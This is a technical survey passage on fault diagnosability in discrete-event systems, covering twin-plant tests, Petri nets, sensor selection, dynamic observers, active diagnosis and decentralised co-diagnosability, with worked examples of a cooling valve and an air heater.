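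The disagreement comes from how the definitions treat runs that end. The 1995 formula requires a diagnosis only after $n$ further events, so it exempts any run that halts sooner. In 2006, Qiu and Kumar used a stronger definition, which requires the observer to be certain after $n$ further events or as soon as the system halts. Zhang points out that adding self-loops never changes whether a system is diagnosable under the stronger definition, provided the added event is not itself a fault, and that the two definitions are equivalent once the loops are in place. Cassez's formal definition counts steps after the fault as the 1995 formula does, so the claim that self-loops are harmless is strictly wrong under that definition.

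The stronger definition is better for most plants. When a plant stops after a fault without giving a signal, the operator badly needs a diagnosis, and a definition under which the fault counts as diagnosable is no help. To apply the stronger definition, the engineer should add the unobservable self-loops and use a test that allows them.

### A property of pairs of runs

Most requirements on a system apply to one run at a time. For example, a single run that overflows violates "the tank never overflows", whatever else the system might have done. But a run in which the valve sticks and the controller goes on issuing commands is a counterexample to diagnosability only if the system also has a healthy run with the same observations.

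Bollig states this as a condition on two runs, for an observer who notices every step. A fault is diagnosable within $D$ steps if, for all runs $w$ and $w'$ of the system and every step $k$,

$$\text{fault in } w \text{ at } k \;\text{ and }\; \text{obs}(w_{\le k+D}) = \text{obs}(w'_{\le k+D}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{fault in } w'_{\le k+D}.$$

Here $w_{\le k+D}$ is the run $w$ up to step $k+D$, and obs gives what the observer sees of it. Computer scientists call such conditions on several runs hyperproperties, and have developed logics for expressing them that include variables for runs.

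A logic of knowledge can express the same condition without mentioning a second run:

$$\mathsf{G}\,(e \to \mathsf{X}^D\, \mathsf{K}\, \mathsf{P}\, e).$$

In words, it is always the case (G) that if the error $e$ occurs, then $D$ steps later ($\mathsf{X}^D$) the observer knows (K) that it occurred at some point in the past (P). The observer knows something if it is true in every run that would have produced the same observations so far, so the second run is implicit in K. An advantage of the notation is that $e$ can be any formula, such as one that describes a wrong order of operations, and not just a single event. But a general checker for this logic can be extremely slow, because each nested use of K may require another construction of sets of states, like the one used to build the diagnoser. For plain diagnosability, Bollig instead uses the search for two runs, which takes polynomial time.

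The two-run condition also determines whether an observer can confirm that a system is healthy. Bollig proves that if an observer can always detect a fault within $D$ steps, then as long as no fault has occurred, it can also always confirm that the system was free of faults up to $D$ steps ago. Both abilities fail exactly when a run that has been faulty for $D$ steps looks like a healthy one.

It also helps explain why opacity, the security property from the first section, is harder to test. Refuting diagnosability requires two runs that match, whereas refuting opacity requires a secret run that *no* non-secret run matches. Establishing this generally means keeping track of every non-secret run that is still possible, so the test again has to handle sets of states. For automata, testing the standard versions of opacity is PSPACE-complete.

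### Petri nets and infinite state spaces

Everything so far assumes a finite number of states. A Petri net does not have this restriction. It has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add them to others. A state of the net is the number of tokens in each place. If tokens can pile up without limit, as jobs can in a queue, the net has infinitely many states.

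In such a net, the observer may always detect a fault eventually, yet with no bound on the delay. *A New Approach for Diagnosability Analysis of Petri Nets Using Verifier Nets* (Cabasino, Giua and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that can be pictured as a machine with a buffer. The machine first loads any number of parts, with a visible signal for each. It then switches to unloading, either normally or with a fault, and no sensor registers which. In both cases it can unload at most as many parts as it loaded, and the unloading signals look the same. Its only other signal is $c$ if it is healthy and $d$ if it is faulty. After loading $k$ parts, a faulty machine can unload $k$ times before it has to produce $d$, so the observer may have to wait for $k+1$ events. The delay is unbounded because $k$ has no limit. Bollig's system $S_4$ behaved in the same way only because an acceptance condition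 excluded some of its runs. The Petri net needs no such condition, because the counting argument fails when there are infinitely many pairs of states.

Cabasino and colleagues adapt the twin-plant idea to these nets. They build a verifier net by joining the net to a copy without fault transitions, so that transitions with the same visible label fire together. They search its infinite state space using a coverability graph, a finite graph in which $\omega$ stands for any token count that can grow without limit. The fault is diagnosable if the verifier net can't repeat any sequence of transitions forever after the fault has occurred.

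A loop in the coverability graph does not prove that the net can repeat that loop forever. In the buffer example, the graph has a loop after the fault in which both copies unload a part, because $\omega$ minus one is still $\omega$. But each pass through the loop uses up a part, so the buffer eventually runs empty. Cabasino and colleagues therefore use linear programming to check whether a full pass can leave every place with at least as many tokens as before. They also give a second condition for whether a uniform delay bound exists, and a procedure that computes the bound when it does.

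They assume that the net never halts after a fault, but they don't exclude unobservable loops. Read literally, their condition therefore has the weakness that Zhang found elsewhere. If the healthy copy can repeat an unobservable transition forever, the verifier net has a repeatable sequence after the fault, even when the faulty copy's next event would reveal the fault. The condition must also require the faulty copy to move during that sequence.

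Diagnosability remains decidable for Petri nets with infinitely many states, so some algorithm always gives the right answer in finite time. Testing it takes far more computation than for automata, though. According to Zhang, the problem has an EXPSPACE lower bound, so in the worst case any algorithm needs memory exponential in the size of the net. Even verifying the assumption that the net doesn't halt after a fault takes a lot of computation, because Cabasino and colleagues reduce it to the general deadlock problem for Petri nets, which is also EXPSPACE-hard.

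## Which sensors or control changes make a fault diagnosable?

When a fault is not diagnosable, the twin-plant test returns a faulty run and a healthy run that look the same to the observer. An engineer can remove this ambiguity by making another event observable, usually with a new sensor, or by changing the controller so that one of the two runs never happens.

### Choosing the cheapest sensors

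Let $\Sigma$ be the set of events that the available sensors could detect, and let $c(\sigma)$ be the cost of observing the event $\sigma$. The sensor-selection problem is to find the set $\Sigma_o$ that achieves

$$\min_{\Sigma_o \subseteq \Sigma}\ \sum_{\sigma \in \Sigma_o} c(\sigma) \quad \text{such that } f \text{ is diagnosable when the observer sees exactly the events in } \Sigma_o.$$

If all events cost the same, this means finding the smallest set that works.

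A diagnosable fault stays diagnosable when a new sensor adds an event to $\Sigma_o$, and its delay bound can't grow. Two runs that look alike with the new sensor also look alike without it, because deleting the same events from identical sequences leaves identical sequences.

This holds for ideal sensors. A real flow sensor can fail, and the engineer then has to add its failure to the model as a new unobservable event, which changes the language $L$ as well as the projection $P$. A missing "flow" signal might now mean either a stuck valve or a failed sensor, and the argument above no longer applies.

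For the cooling valve, no single event is enough. An observer who sees only "open", only "close" or only "dry" gets the same endless repetition from a healthy valve and a stuck one. "Flow" looks more promising, because a stuck valve never produces it. But an observer without a clock can't distinguish a valve that will never signal "flow" again from one that hasn't done so yet. Of the six possible pairs, five work:

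| Observable events | Healthy cycle | Stuck cycle | What reveals the fault | Delay bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flow, dry | flow, dry | dry, dry | "dry" with no "flow" since the last "dry" | 2 |
| close, dry | close, dry | dry, close, dry | "dry" with no "close" since the last "dry" | 2 |
| close, flow | flow, close | close | "close" with no "flow" since the last "close" | 3 |
| open, dry | open, dry | open, dry, dry | two "dry" signals with no "open" between them | 4 |
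| open, flow | open, flow | open | two "open" commands with no "flow" between them | 5 |
| open, close | open, close | open, close | nothing | none |

Equally small sets of observable events can differ a lot in detection delay. An observer who sees "dry" and "close" detects the fault after two events, while one who sees "dry" and "open" needs four. The second observer has to wait for the stuck valve to go through most of a cycle, because this observer also sees "dry" right after "open" when the valve is healthy, having missed the "flow" and "close" in between.

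A monitoring program can normally read the controller's commands at no cost, so only "flow" and "dry" cost money to observe. The cheapest choice is a sensor for one of them. A sensor for "dry" alone gives a delay bound of 2, the same as observing all four events, while a sensor for "flow" alone gives the bound of 3 found earlier.

The deadline for detecting a fault can change how many sensors the observer needs. *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, by Cassez and Tripakis, gives an example in which a faulty system produces $a$, $b$, $a$ and a healthy one produces a single event, either $a$ or $b$. To raise the alarm within two steps of the fault, the observer must see both $a$ and $b$. If three steps are acceptable, seeing $a$ alone is enough, since only a faulty system produces it twice.

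### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that deciding whether $n$ observable events are enough to make a fault diagnosable is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the twin-plant test can check a proposed set of events in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

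Cassez and Tripakis give a shorter proof based on cliques. A clique in a graph is a set of vertices in which every two are joined by an edge, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of $n$ vertices is NP-complete. They turn this into a sensor problem by building a system with one event for each vertex. The healthy system produces no visible events. For every pair of vertices $a$ and $b$ that are not joined, the system also has a faulty run in which $f$ occurs, then $a$, then $b$, and then nothing visible.

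If the observer sees neither $a$ nor $b$, this faulty run looks just like the healthy one. If the observer sees at least one of them, the fault is certain within two steps. The fault is therefore diagnosable exactly when every two unobserved events are joined, which means that the unobserved events form a clique. The engineer can leave out $n$ sensors exactly when the graph has a clique of $n$ vertices, so a fast method for choosing sensors would also find cliques quickly.

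The problem is hard because of the number of candidate sensors, not the number of states. Twenty candidates give about a million possible sets, which a computer can test one by one if the model is small, but sixty give about $10^{18}$, which is too many. Adding sensors never makes a diagnosable fault undiagnosable, so if a set fails the test, all its subsets fail too. Skipping those subsets shortens the search, but the worst case is still exponential.

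Finding a set from which no sensor can be dropped is much easier than finding the smallest set. The engineer starts with every sensor, tries removing each in turn, and keeps only those whose removal makes the diagnosability test fail. This takes one test per sensor. Jiang, Kumar and Garcia (2003), in *Optimal sensor selection for discrete-event systems with partial observation*, call such a set optimal, though it can be far from the smallest. Suppose every fault triggers a common event $h$ and then one of ten local events, and a healthy system produces none of these events. Observing $h$ is enough. But if the engineer tries removing the sensor for $h$ first, the test still passes, and the engineer must then keep the sensors for all ten local events.

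A general solver can also do the search. *Sensor Placement for Online Fault Diagnosis* (2022) uses answer-set programming, in which the user writes rules and a solver looks for combinations that satisfy them. One rule places $m$ sensors among the components, others enumerate the possible sets of faulty components, and a solution must let the diagnosis algorithm identify the faulty components in every case. For continuous models, Frisk and Krysander, in *Sensor placement for maximum fault isolability*, use only the structure of the equations, so their method can handle large nonlinear models, including one of an industrial valve. Because the method ignores numerical values, it can't show whether the chosen sensors would detect a fault despite noise.

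Some sensors detect several events without distinguishing them. Cassez and Tripakis describe such a sensor with a mask, a function that gives each event an output or no output, and ask how few different outputs are enough for diagnosis. In the two-step example above, observing only $a$ or only $b$ misses the deadline, but giving both events the same output meets it, because any two signals prove the fault. A shared output can also hide a fault. If the cooling system's sensor reported "flow" and "dry" with the same signal, even an observer who saw both commands couldn't tell a healthy valve from a stuck one.

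Finding the smallest number of outputs is NP-complete too. The proof uses graph colouring, the problem of giving joined vertices different colours. For each edge between $u$ and $v$, the system has a faulty run with $u$ then $v$ where a healthy run has $v$ then $u$. The two runs look different only if the mask gives $u$ and $v$ different outputs, so $n$ outputs are enough exactly when $n$ colours are. In Petri nets, the labels on the transitions act as a mask. *Optimal sensor selection for diagnosability enforcement of discrete event systems* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes an undiagnosable net diagnosable by designing new labels.

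### Switching sensors on when needed

Keeping a sensor on can drain its battery or take up processing time. Cassez and Tripakis (2010), in *Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers*, study observers that choose after each observation which events to watch next. In their example, a faulty system produces $a$ and then $b$, and a healthy one produces $b$ and then $a$. An observer with a fixed set of sensors must watch both events throughout. A dynamic observer needs only one sensor on at a time, because it can watch for $a$ first and switch to $b$ once $a$ has occurred. If it then observes $b$, the fault has occurred.

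For the cooling valve, the observer can watch for "open" alone, then switch to watching for "flow" and "dry" once "open" occurs. Seeing "dry" proves the fault. After "flow", the observer goes back to watching for "open". The delay bound is still 2. In a healthy cycle, the observer watches two events for one step and one event for the other three, an average of 1.25 events per step, compared with 2 if it watched "flow" and "dry" all the time.

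The observer could watch even fewer events on average by checking for "flow" and "dry" only after every $m$-th "open". The average then falls to $1 + 1/(4m)$, and the delay bound rises to $4m-2$. With $m = 10$, the observer watches 1.025 events on average and may need 38 events to detect a stuck valve. The average can't fall below 1 while the valve is healthy, because an observer of this kind changes what it watches only when it sees an event, so if it stopped watching all events, it could never start again.

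Cassez and Tripakis check a given dynamic observer by combining it with the system model. Each state of the combined model pairs a system state with an observer state, and any event the observer isn't monitoring in that state is treated as unobservable. The ordinary diagnosability test then applies. The combined model has at most as many states as the product of the two state counts, so the check takes polynomial time. Computing the observer's average cost, which is the highest average along any loop of the combined model, also takes polynomial time.

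Designing an observer is harder. Cassez and Tripakis treat it as a game between an observer and an opponent who controls a faulty and a healthy copy of the system:

1. The observer chooses a set of events to watch.
2. The opponent moves either copy through events that the observer isn't watching, as often as it likes.
3. When the opponent wants to produce a watched event, both copies must produce it together. The observer then sees the event and chooses a new set.

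The opponent wins if it gets the faulty copy past the allowed delay of $k$ steps after the fault while the healthy copy still matches. An observer is valid if it can always prevent this. The game is like the twin plant, except that the set of observable events changes during the game. The observer can't see the copies' positions and must choose based on what it has observed, so solving the game requires tracking sets of possible positions, much as the diagnoser does.

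The result is a "most permissive observer", which lists every safe choice at every point. Its size is exponential in the size of the model and in $k$, and doubly exponential in the number of events. Choosing the cheapest option at each point is then a second game, in which the observer tries to minimise a long-run average. With $n$ states, $m$ transitions and $|\Sigma|$ events, the whole computation takes time of order

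$$|\Sigma| \cdot m \cdot 2^{n^2} \cdot 2^k \cdot 2^{2^{|\Sigma|}}.$$

For the cooling valve with a delay limit of 2, the formula gives more than $10^{26}$ steps, although the policy above is easy to find by hand. This is a worst-case bound and, like the general delay bounds, a poor guide to small examples, but it is a reason not to expect the method to handle hundreds of sensors. The method also needs the delay limit $k$ in advance, and the 2010 paper leaves open how to find all valid observers without one.

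Others have set less ambitious goals or used different models. In *Dynamic Sensor Activation for Event Diagnosis*, Wang, Lafortune and colleagues look for a minimal policy, meaning that no policy with strictly less sensor use keeps the fault diagnosable. As with fixed sensor sets, a minimal policy need not have the lowest cost. *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems*, by Yin and Lafortune, extends the most permissive observer to other properties, including opacity. In *Active Acquisition of Information for Diagnosis and Supervisory Control*, Thorsley and Teneketzis (2007) had already used dynamic programming to compute one optimal policy, including for systems with random behaviour. Cassez and Tripakis point out that this work gives no upper bound on the computation required.

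A clock can reduce sensor use further. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (2010) gives an example in which either $b$ or $c$ can follow $a$, so an observer without a clock must watch for both. An observer with a clock can tell from the time at which $a$ occurs which one to watch for, so it needs only one sensor at a time.

Developers usually turn off runtime monitoring in released software because it slows programs down too much. In *Selective Monitoring*, Grigore and Kiefer (2018) ask how few of a program's messages a monitor must read to reach a verdict as often as one that reads them all. Their monitor can skip a chosen number of messages and then resume, so the number missed is always known, whereas Cassez and Tripakis's observers don't detect unwatched events. Grigore and Kiefer model the program as a Markov chain, in which each step has a known probability, and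 aim to minimise the expected number of messages read.

No algorithm can decide in general whether the expected number of observations can be brought below a given threshold, even for diagnosable systems. The problem becomes easy if every message identifies the program's current state. The best policy, or one very close to it, is then to skip messages until one more skip might make a verdict impossible. An algorithm can construct this policy in polynomial time without knowing the probabilities. Grigore and Kiefer tried it on 11 popular Java projects and found that it could halve the number of observations on average. Most plants with hidden faults fall outside this easy case, though, because their visible events seldom reveal the exact state.

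### Changing the controller

Engineers usually design the controller first and add fault diagnosis afterwards. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, use a pump and a valve to show what can go wrong. The valve can stick open or stick closed, and the only sensor registers whether water is flowing. When there is demand for water, the controller must start the pump and open the valve. When there is none, it must stop the pump and close the valve. The requirements don't specify which action comes first in either case.

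Diagnosability depends on the controller as well as the plant. For example, two controllers can meet the same requirements on the same plant with the same sensor. The first starts the pump, opens the valve, closes the valve and stops the pump. The pump therefore runs at times when the valve should be closed, and any flow at those times shows that the valve has stuck open. The second opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump and closes the valve. The pump never runs while the valve should be closed, so a valve that has stuck open behaves exactly like a healthy one and the fault is not diagnosable.

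In active diagnosis, as Sampath and colleagues define it, the controller prevents behaviour that would keep a fault hidden. It can disable controllable events, such as commands, but not uncontrollable ones, such as faults and sensor readings. It chooses which events to disable based on what it has observed. The aim is to make every fault diagnosable while keeping as much of the plant's behaviour as possible.

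Removing behaviour can remove the evidence of a fault, even though it can't create a new pair of the matching runs that make a fault undiagnosable. Suppose that after a visible event $a$, the system either fails and then produces $d$, or does something harmless and unseen and then produces $c$. The fault is diagnosable because $d$ reveals it. If a controller disables both $c$ and $d$, the system stops after $a$ either way, and an observer can't tell whether it has failed. Sampath and colleagues prove that a restricted version of a diagnosable system remains diagnosable as long as it never halts where the original could have continued.

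For the same reason, they use a stronger definition of diagnosability that also covers runs that end. They assume that the observer can recognise that the system has stopped for good, and they represent this with an extra event called "Stop". Adding silent loops at dead ends, as in the repair discussed for the twin-plant test, would not give the observer this information. A real monitor would need something like a time limit to detect a stop.

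A further difficulty is that there may be no single largest diagnosable behaviour. A system that always fails at the start is trivially diagnosable, and so is one that never fails, but a system that can do either may not be. Sampath and colleagues avoid this by fixing in advance how often the system may go round each indeterminate cycle in its diagnoser. They also assume that the controller can't disable events it doesn't observe. The construction then has a unique largest result, which it finds as follows:

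1. Build the diagnoser and cut every indeterminate cycle after the permitted number of rounds, $l$.
2. If a cut would require disabling an uncontrollable event, remove the state in which that event can occur. Continue backwards until the controller has to disable only controllable events.
3. Remove every state in which the system might now have stopped while the observer is still uncertain about the fault.
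4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure must end because it only removes states from a finite machine. The remaining machine serves as the controller, since its transitions show which events to allow, and its fault labels also give the diagnosis. Building the diagnoser can take exponential time, but each later step takes time polynomial in the size of the machines built at the start.

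Increasing $l$ never reduces the behaviour the controller permits and never shortens the detection delay, and beyond some point each extra round lengthens the delay. In the cooling valve example with a "wait" event, if the controller may wait at most $w$ times in a row before it issues "open", the fault becomes diagnosable with a delay bound of $w+2$.

For the pump and valve, the diagnoser has 32 states, and the procedure gives a controller that is less restrictive than a fixed sequence of commands. The controller allows the bad order (open the valve, start the pump, stop the pump, close the valve) provided that it next starts the pump before opening the valve, so that the flow sensor can reveal a valve stuck open. However, running a pump against a closed valve for long can overheat the pump, a risk the model leaves out, so an engineer might prefer to buy a position sensor for the valve.

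Changing the controller can't always replace adding a sensor. If the observer of the cooling valve receives only the commands, any controller that keeps operating the valve will leave the fault undiagnosable, no matter which events it disables.

Later researchers treated active diagnosis as a game between the controller and the plant. Deciding whether a suitable controller exists takes exponential time in the worst case, and their constructions match that bound. The resulting controllers are nearly as small as possible and have nearly the shortest possible diagnosis delay.

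Since diagnosability depends on the controller, replacing the controller can invalidate an earlier proof. The result about restricted systems implies that every diagnosable fault stays diagnosable if the new controller produces only runs that the old one could also produce and never halts the plant where the old one would have continued. If the new controller can issue commands in a new order, whether it is hand-written or a trained neural network, the diagnosability test must be repeated.

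### Inputs designed as tests

A controller can also issue commands whose only purpose is to reveal a fault. This is common in maintenance, when the plant is out of service and a technician can run a test sequence. Sampath and colleagues note that their method, with some changes, can generate such sequences. The designer starts with a model that allows every feasible test command in any order, removes the sequences that lead into indeterminate cycles, and chooses among the rest by delay and cost.

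In systems with continuous quantities, the corresponding question is how large an input must be before its effect on a faulty system stands out from noise. Suppose the cooling valve no longer sticks completely but opens to only 80% of the commanded flow, and the flow meter can be wrong by up to 0.5 litres per minute. For a commanded flow of $u$ litres per minute, a healthy valve gives a reading between $u - 0.5$ and $u + 0.5$, and a faulty one gives a reading between $0.8u - 0.5$ and $0.8u + 0.5$. The two ranges are disjoint only if

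$$0.8u + 0.5 < u - 0.5, \quad\text{that is,}\quad u > 5.$$

If the plant normally runs at 3 litres per minute, the readings may never prove the fault, but a single reading during a short test at 6 litres per minute is enough to tell whether the fault is present.

The same idea works for a sequence of inputs to a linear system. Let $u$ now be the whole input sequence and $y$ the whole sequence of measurements. The healthy model predicts $y = G_0u + e_0$ and the faulty one $y = G_1u + e_1$. The matrices $G_0$ and $G_1$ describe how each system responds to the input. The terms $e_0$ and $e_1$ contain everything unknown, such as the initial state, disturbances and measurement noise, and can take any value in the bounded sets $E_0$ and $E_1$. The input guarantees a diagnosis if no measurement sequence fits both models:

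$$(G_0 - G_1)\,u \;\ne\; e_1 - e_0 \qquad \text{for all } e_0 \in E_0,\ e_1 \in E_1.$$

If $G_0$ and $G_1$ are equal, the choice of input does not affect whether the fault can be diagnosed. The discrete-event counterpart is a valve that accepts the same commands whether or not it is stuck.

Since a test disturbs the plant, the designer looks for the smallest input that guarantees a diagnosis and stays within the limits of the pumps and valves. When $E_0$ and $E_1$ are convex, the inputs that fail to guarantee a diagnosis form a convex set, so the designer has to minimise over the inputs outside it. This is harder than minimising over the inside, because the best point in one direction may be much worse than the best point in another. If the set has flat faces, the designer can solve one easy problem for each face and take the smallest answer, but the number of faces can grow quickly with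 the length of the test. With several possible faults, one input has to separate every pair of models, unless the designer splits the test into stages and chooses each input after seeing the previous readings.

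## What if each observer sees only part of the system?

Sending every sensor signal in a large plant or network to one observer is often impractical. The Discrete Event Systems Group at the University of Michigan lists communication networks, manufacturing systems and power systems as cases where information is spread over many sites. *Decentralized Approach for Fault Diagnosis* adds that manufacturing systems are too large for central diagnosis. Engineers therefore place an observer at each site. Each observer has a model of the whole system but receives only the events its own sensors detect.

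One way for the observers to work together is to report to a coordinator, which makes the diagnosis. *Coordinated decentralized protocols for failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Debouk, Lafortune and Teneketzis, 2000) presents three protocols for doing this. A protocol specifies what each observer computes, what it sends and how the coordinator decides. Under certain assumptions, the three protocols can diagnose every fault that a single observer with all the sensors could.

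*Decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems* (Qiu and Kumar, 2006) uses no coordinator. Each observer makes its own diagnosis without exchanging messages, and an alarm from any one of them is enough to declare a fault. Researchers call this arrangement decentralised. In a distributed arrangement, the observers still make their own diagnoses but share what they have observed. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where these messages arrive late.

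### Co-diagnosability

Co-diagnosability is the property that at least one of several separate observers detects each fault within a bounded delay, without pooling what they see. Let $P_i$ be the projection that deletes every event observer $i$ does not see. The fault $f$ is co-diagnosable if

$$(\exists n)\,(\forall s \text{ ending in } f)\,(\forall t \in L/s)\;\big[\,|t| \ge n \;\Rightarrow\; (\exists i)\; \text{every } \omega \in P_i^{-1}[P_i(st)] \cap L \text{ contains } f\,\big].$$

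The only changes from the 1995 definition are the separate projections and "$\exists i$". The "$\exists i$" comes after the run $st$, so different observers may detect the fault on different runs. Suppose every leak sets off either a pressure alarm at one site or a flood alarm at another, and nothing else sets off these alarms. Neither site's observer can detect every leak, but the leak is co-diagnosable.

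If a fault is co-diagnosable, a single observer who sees everything the separate observers see can also diagnose it, with a delay bound no larger than theirs. But a fault that the single observer can diagnose may not be co-diagnosable. In the cooling valve example, suppose observer A sees only "open" and observer B sees only "dry". Neither can detect the fault alone, but an observer who sees both events can detect it from two "dry" signals with no "open" between them, with a delay bound of 4.

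The separate observers fail because each one's observations match a different healthy run. If the valve sticks at the start and goes through one faulty cycle, A has seen one "open", which fits one healthy cycle, and B has seen two "dry" signals, which fit two healthy cycles. No healthy run contains one "open" and two "dry" signals. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) proves that, in general, co-diagnosability fails exactly when there are faulty runs, continuing arbitrarily long after the fault, that each observer can match to some healthy run. An observer with pooled information fails only if a single healthy run matches all the observations.

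A coordinator can detect the fault here if A and B send it running totals of "open" commands and "dry" signals, because in a healthy run the number of "dry" signals never exceeds the number of "open" commands. If A and B instead send the sets of states they consider possible, and the coordinator keeps the states common to both, it never detects the fault. This is because each observer's set contains all eight states of the model once the observer has seen its first event, and the set never shrinks after that. *Decentralized failure diagnosis in discrete event systems* (2006) studies coordinators that collect the observers' estimates at irregular intervals and combine them.

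A bounded delay can still be too long if the fault does damage quickly. *Decentralized Diagnosis of Event-Driven Systems for Safely Reacting to Failures* defines a stronger property, safe-codiagnosability, under which some observer must detect the fault before the system violates its safety requirements.

### The cost of adding observers

The twin-plant test extends to $m$ observers. The engineer runs one faulty copy of the model beside $m$ healthy copies, one for each observer. Any event that observer $i$ sees must occur in the faulty copy and healthy copy $i$ at the same time, but the healthy copies may follow different runs. The fault is not co-diagnosable exactly when the product of these copies can enter, after the fault, a loop in which the faulty copy moves. For the valve, such a loop takes the faulty copy through one stuck cycle, A's copy through one healthy cycle and B's copy through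 two.

For a model with $|Q|$ states and $m$ observers, the product has on the order of $|Q|^{m+1}$ states. If the model has 100 states, the product has about a million for two observers and $10^{12}$ for five. The test therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of observers, but each extra observer raises the exponent by one. Cassez gives a delay bound of $2|Q|^m$ for co-diagnosable faults. The exponent should be $m+1$, because the product contains $m+1$ copies of the model. With one observer, the corrected bound is $2|Q|^2$, the same as for the ordinary test.

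Cassez proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of observers is part of the input. It can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Polynomial memory is enough because, as with a single observer, an algorithm can search the product without storing all of it.

The proof that the problem is this hard relies on an older result by Kozen: deciding whether several finite automata all accept some common word is PSPACE-complete. In a slightly adapted form, the proof turns automata $B_0, B_1, \dots, B_m$ into a diagnosis problem as follows:

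1. The system has a healthy branch for each of $B_1, \dots, B_m$. Branch $i$ starts with a marker event that every observer except observer $i$ sees. It then produces a word, and if $B_i$ accepts the word, it can go on to produce the event "end" forever.
2. The faulty branch has no marker. It produces a word that $B_0$ accepts, then the fault, then "end" forever.
3. All observers see the words and the "end" events.

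After a fault, observer $i$ sees a word $w$ followed by "end". It can rule out every healthy branch except branch $i$, whose marker it cannot see. Branch $i$ remains possible exactly when $B_i$ accepts $w$. The fault can therefore go undetected by all $m$ observers exactly when all the automata accept some common word. A single observer with the combined information of all $m$ would detect the fault at the first "end", because it would see that no marker had occurred.

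This result conflicts with Moreira, Jesus and Basilio's 2011 claim that their test for co-diagnosability runs in polynomial time. Zhang pointed out in 2026 that the test takes exponential time, and that a polynomial one is unlikely to exist because it would make every problem in PSPACE solvable in polynomial time. Zhang adds that the 2011 paper never explicitly defines how to combine the copies when there are two or more observers. Calling the test polynomial is defensible if the number of observers is fixed, and Qiu and Kumar's similar claim about their own algorithms is best read that way. The distinction hardly matters for a plant with two or three control rooms, but it determines whether the test is usable for a network with an observer at every node.

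### When messages arrive late

The harm done by late messages depends on where the delay occurs. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers delays between the plant and each observer, with no messages between observers. Each observer learns of events in the right order, and learns of each one before more than $N$ further events have occurred. Its record is correct but out of date, so a fault that is co-diagnosable within $n$ steps without delays is co-diagnosable within $n+N$ steps with them. Such delays can make a diagnosis miss a fixed deadline, but they can't prevent it permanently. The paper's test takes time polynomial in the number of states and events and in the delay limit, and exponential only in the number of observers.

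Delays between observers can also hide the order of events. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an air heater that has two observers. In a healthy start, the fan produces a regular air flow before the air reaches the right temperature, so the signals are "flow, warm, flow, flow" and so on. If the fan fails to start, the coil overheats and "warm" comes first, although "flow" may follow later, as in "warm, flow, flow". Observer 1 sees only "warm" and observer 2 sees only "flow". Neither can detect the fault alone, because both kinds of start produce one "warm" and any number of "flow" signals. With pooled information, a "warm" before any "flow" reveals the fault after one step.

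The observers send each other time-stamped reports, and every report arrives within $d$ steps. Wang and colleagues calculate $d$ as the distance between the observers divided by a transmission efficiency $T$, rounded up. They had used the same model of delay for a single observer in work first published in 2024. Let $V_i^d(s)$ be the set of records that observer $i$ might hold after a run $s$. Each record contains everything observer $i$ has seen and everything the other observer had seen up to some moment in the last $d$ steps, in the order in which it happened. In this notation, the revised condition is

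$$(\forall s \text{ faulty for } K \text{ steps})\,(\exists i)\,(\forall s' \text{ healthy})\quad V_i^d(s) \cap V_i^d(s') = \varnothing.$$

In words, $K$ steps after any fault, at least one observer must hold a record that no healthy run could have produced, whatever the delays. Wang and colleagues call this $K^T$-codiagnosability. It follows from co-diagnosability within $K$ steps and implies diagnosability within $K$ steps by an observer with pooled information. As message delays grow, it approaches the condition for observers that never communicate.

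If reports in the heater take at most one step, observer 1 detects the fault as soon as it sees "warm", because in a healthy start the report of "flow" would already have arrived. If reports can take two steps, observer 1 can't rule out a healthy start, since that report might still be on its way, and observer 2 has to make the diagnosis. Three steps after the fault, observer 2 has seen "flow" twice and has certainly received the report of "warm", whose time stamp shows that it came before the first "flow". After only two steps, both observers may still have records that fit a healthy start, so the delay bound rises from 1 to 3. For any longer limit $d$ on reporting time, the delay bound is $d+1$.

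Without the time stamps, if reports can take two steps to arrive, each observer might receive its signals and reports in an order that also fits a healthy start, and the observers might never detect the fault. The guarantee therefore requires the two sites' clocks to agree closely enough to put the events in order.

To test the condition, Wang and colleagues build a delay recorder, which extends each state of the model with the number of steps since the fault and a countdown for the report that would distinguish a faulty run from a healthy one. The countdown starts at $d$ when the observed event occurs and reaches zero when the report must have arrived. If a faulty run and a healthy run look alike to an observer and neither countdown has reached zero, the observer may be unable to tell them apart. The test first finds the faulty states that observer 1 may leave unresolved, then checks whether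 observer 2 can resolve them.

The reports to time must be chosen carefully. In the heater, "flow" keeps recurring, so if a recorder restarted its countdown at every "flow", it would look as if the decisive report might never have arrived. With a delay limit of two steps, the final stage of the heater test has 31 states. Observer 1 leaves the fault unresolved in only one of them, where observer 2's countdown is at zero, so the fault is diagnosable within three steps. The method can take exponential time in the worst case, and Wang and colleagues develop it only for two observers, though they say it extends to more.

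Some delays in communication between observers do not delay diagnosis. Suppose observer B of the cooling valve sees "dry" directly and receives reports of "open" from A. In a healthy cycle, "dry" comes three events after "open". If reports take at most three events to arrive, B has always received at least as many reports of "open" as it has seen "dry" signals. A stuck valve violates this condition by the second "dry" at the latest, so the bound on diagnosis delay is still 4.

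### When messages or observers fail

Wang and colleagues assume that every report eventually arrives. Losing reports can be much worse than receiving them late. If the channel from A to B can lose every second report of "open", a healthy cooling valve can give B the record "open, dry, dry, open, dry, dry", which is the same record a stuck valve gives when no reports are lost. The fault is then no longer diagnosable, however long B waits. If the channel can lose at most $r$ reports in total, B can still detect the fault, but the delay bound rises to $4(r+1)$ because B has to see more missing reports than the channel could have lost.

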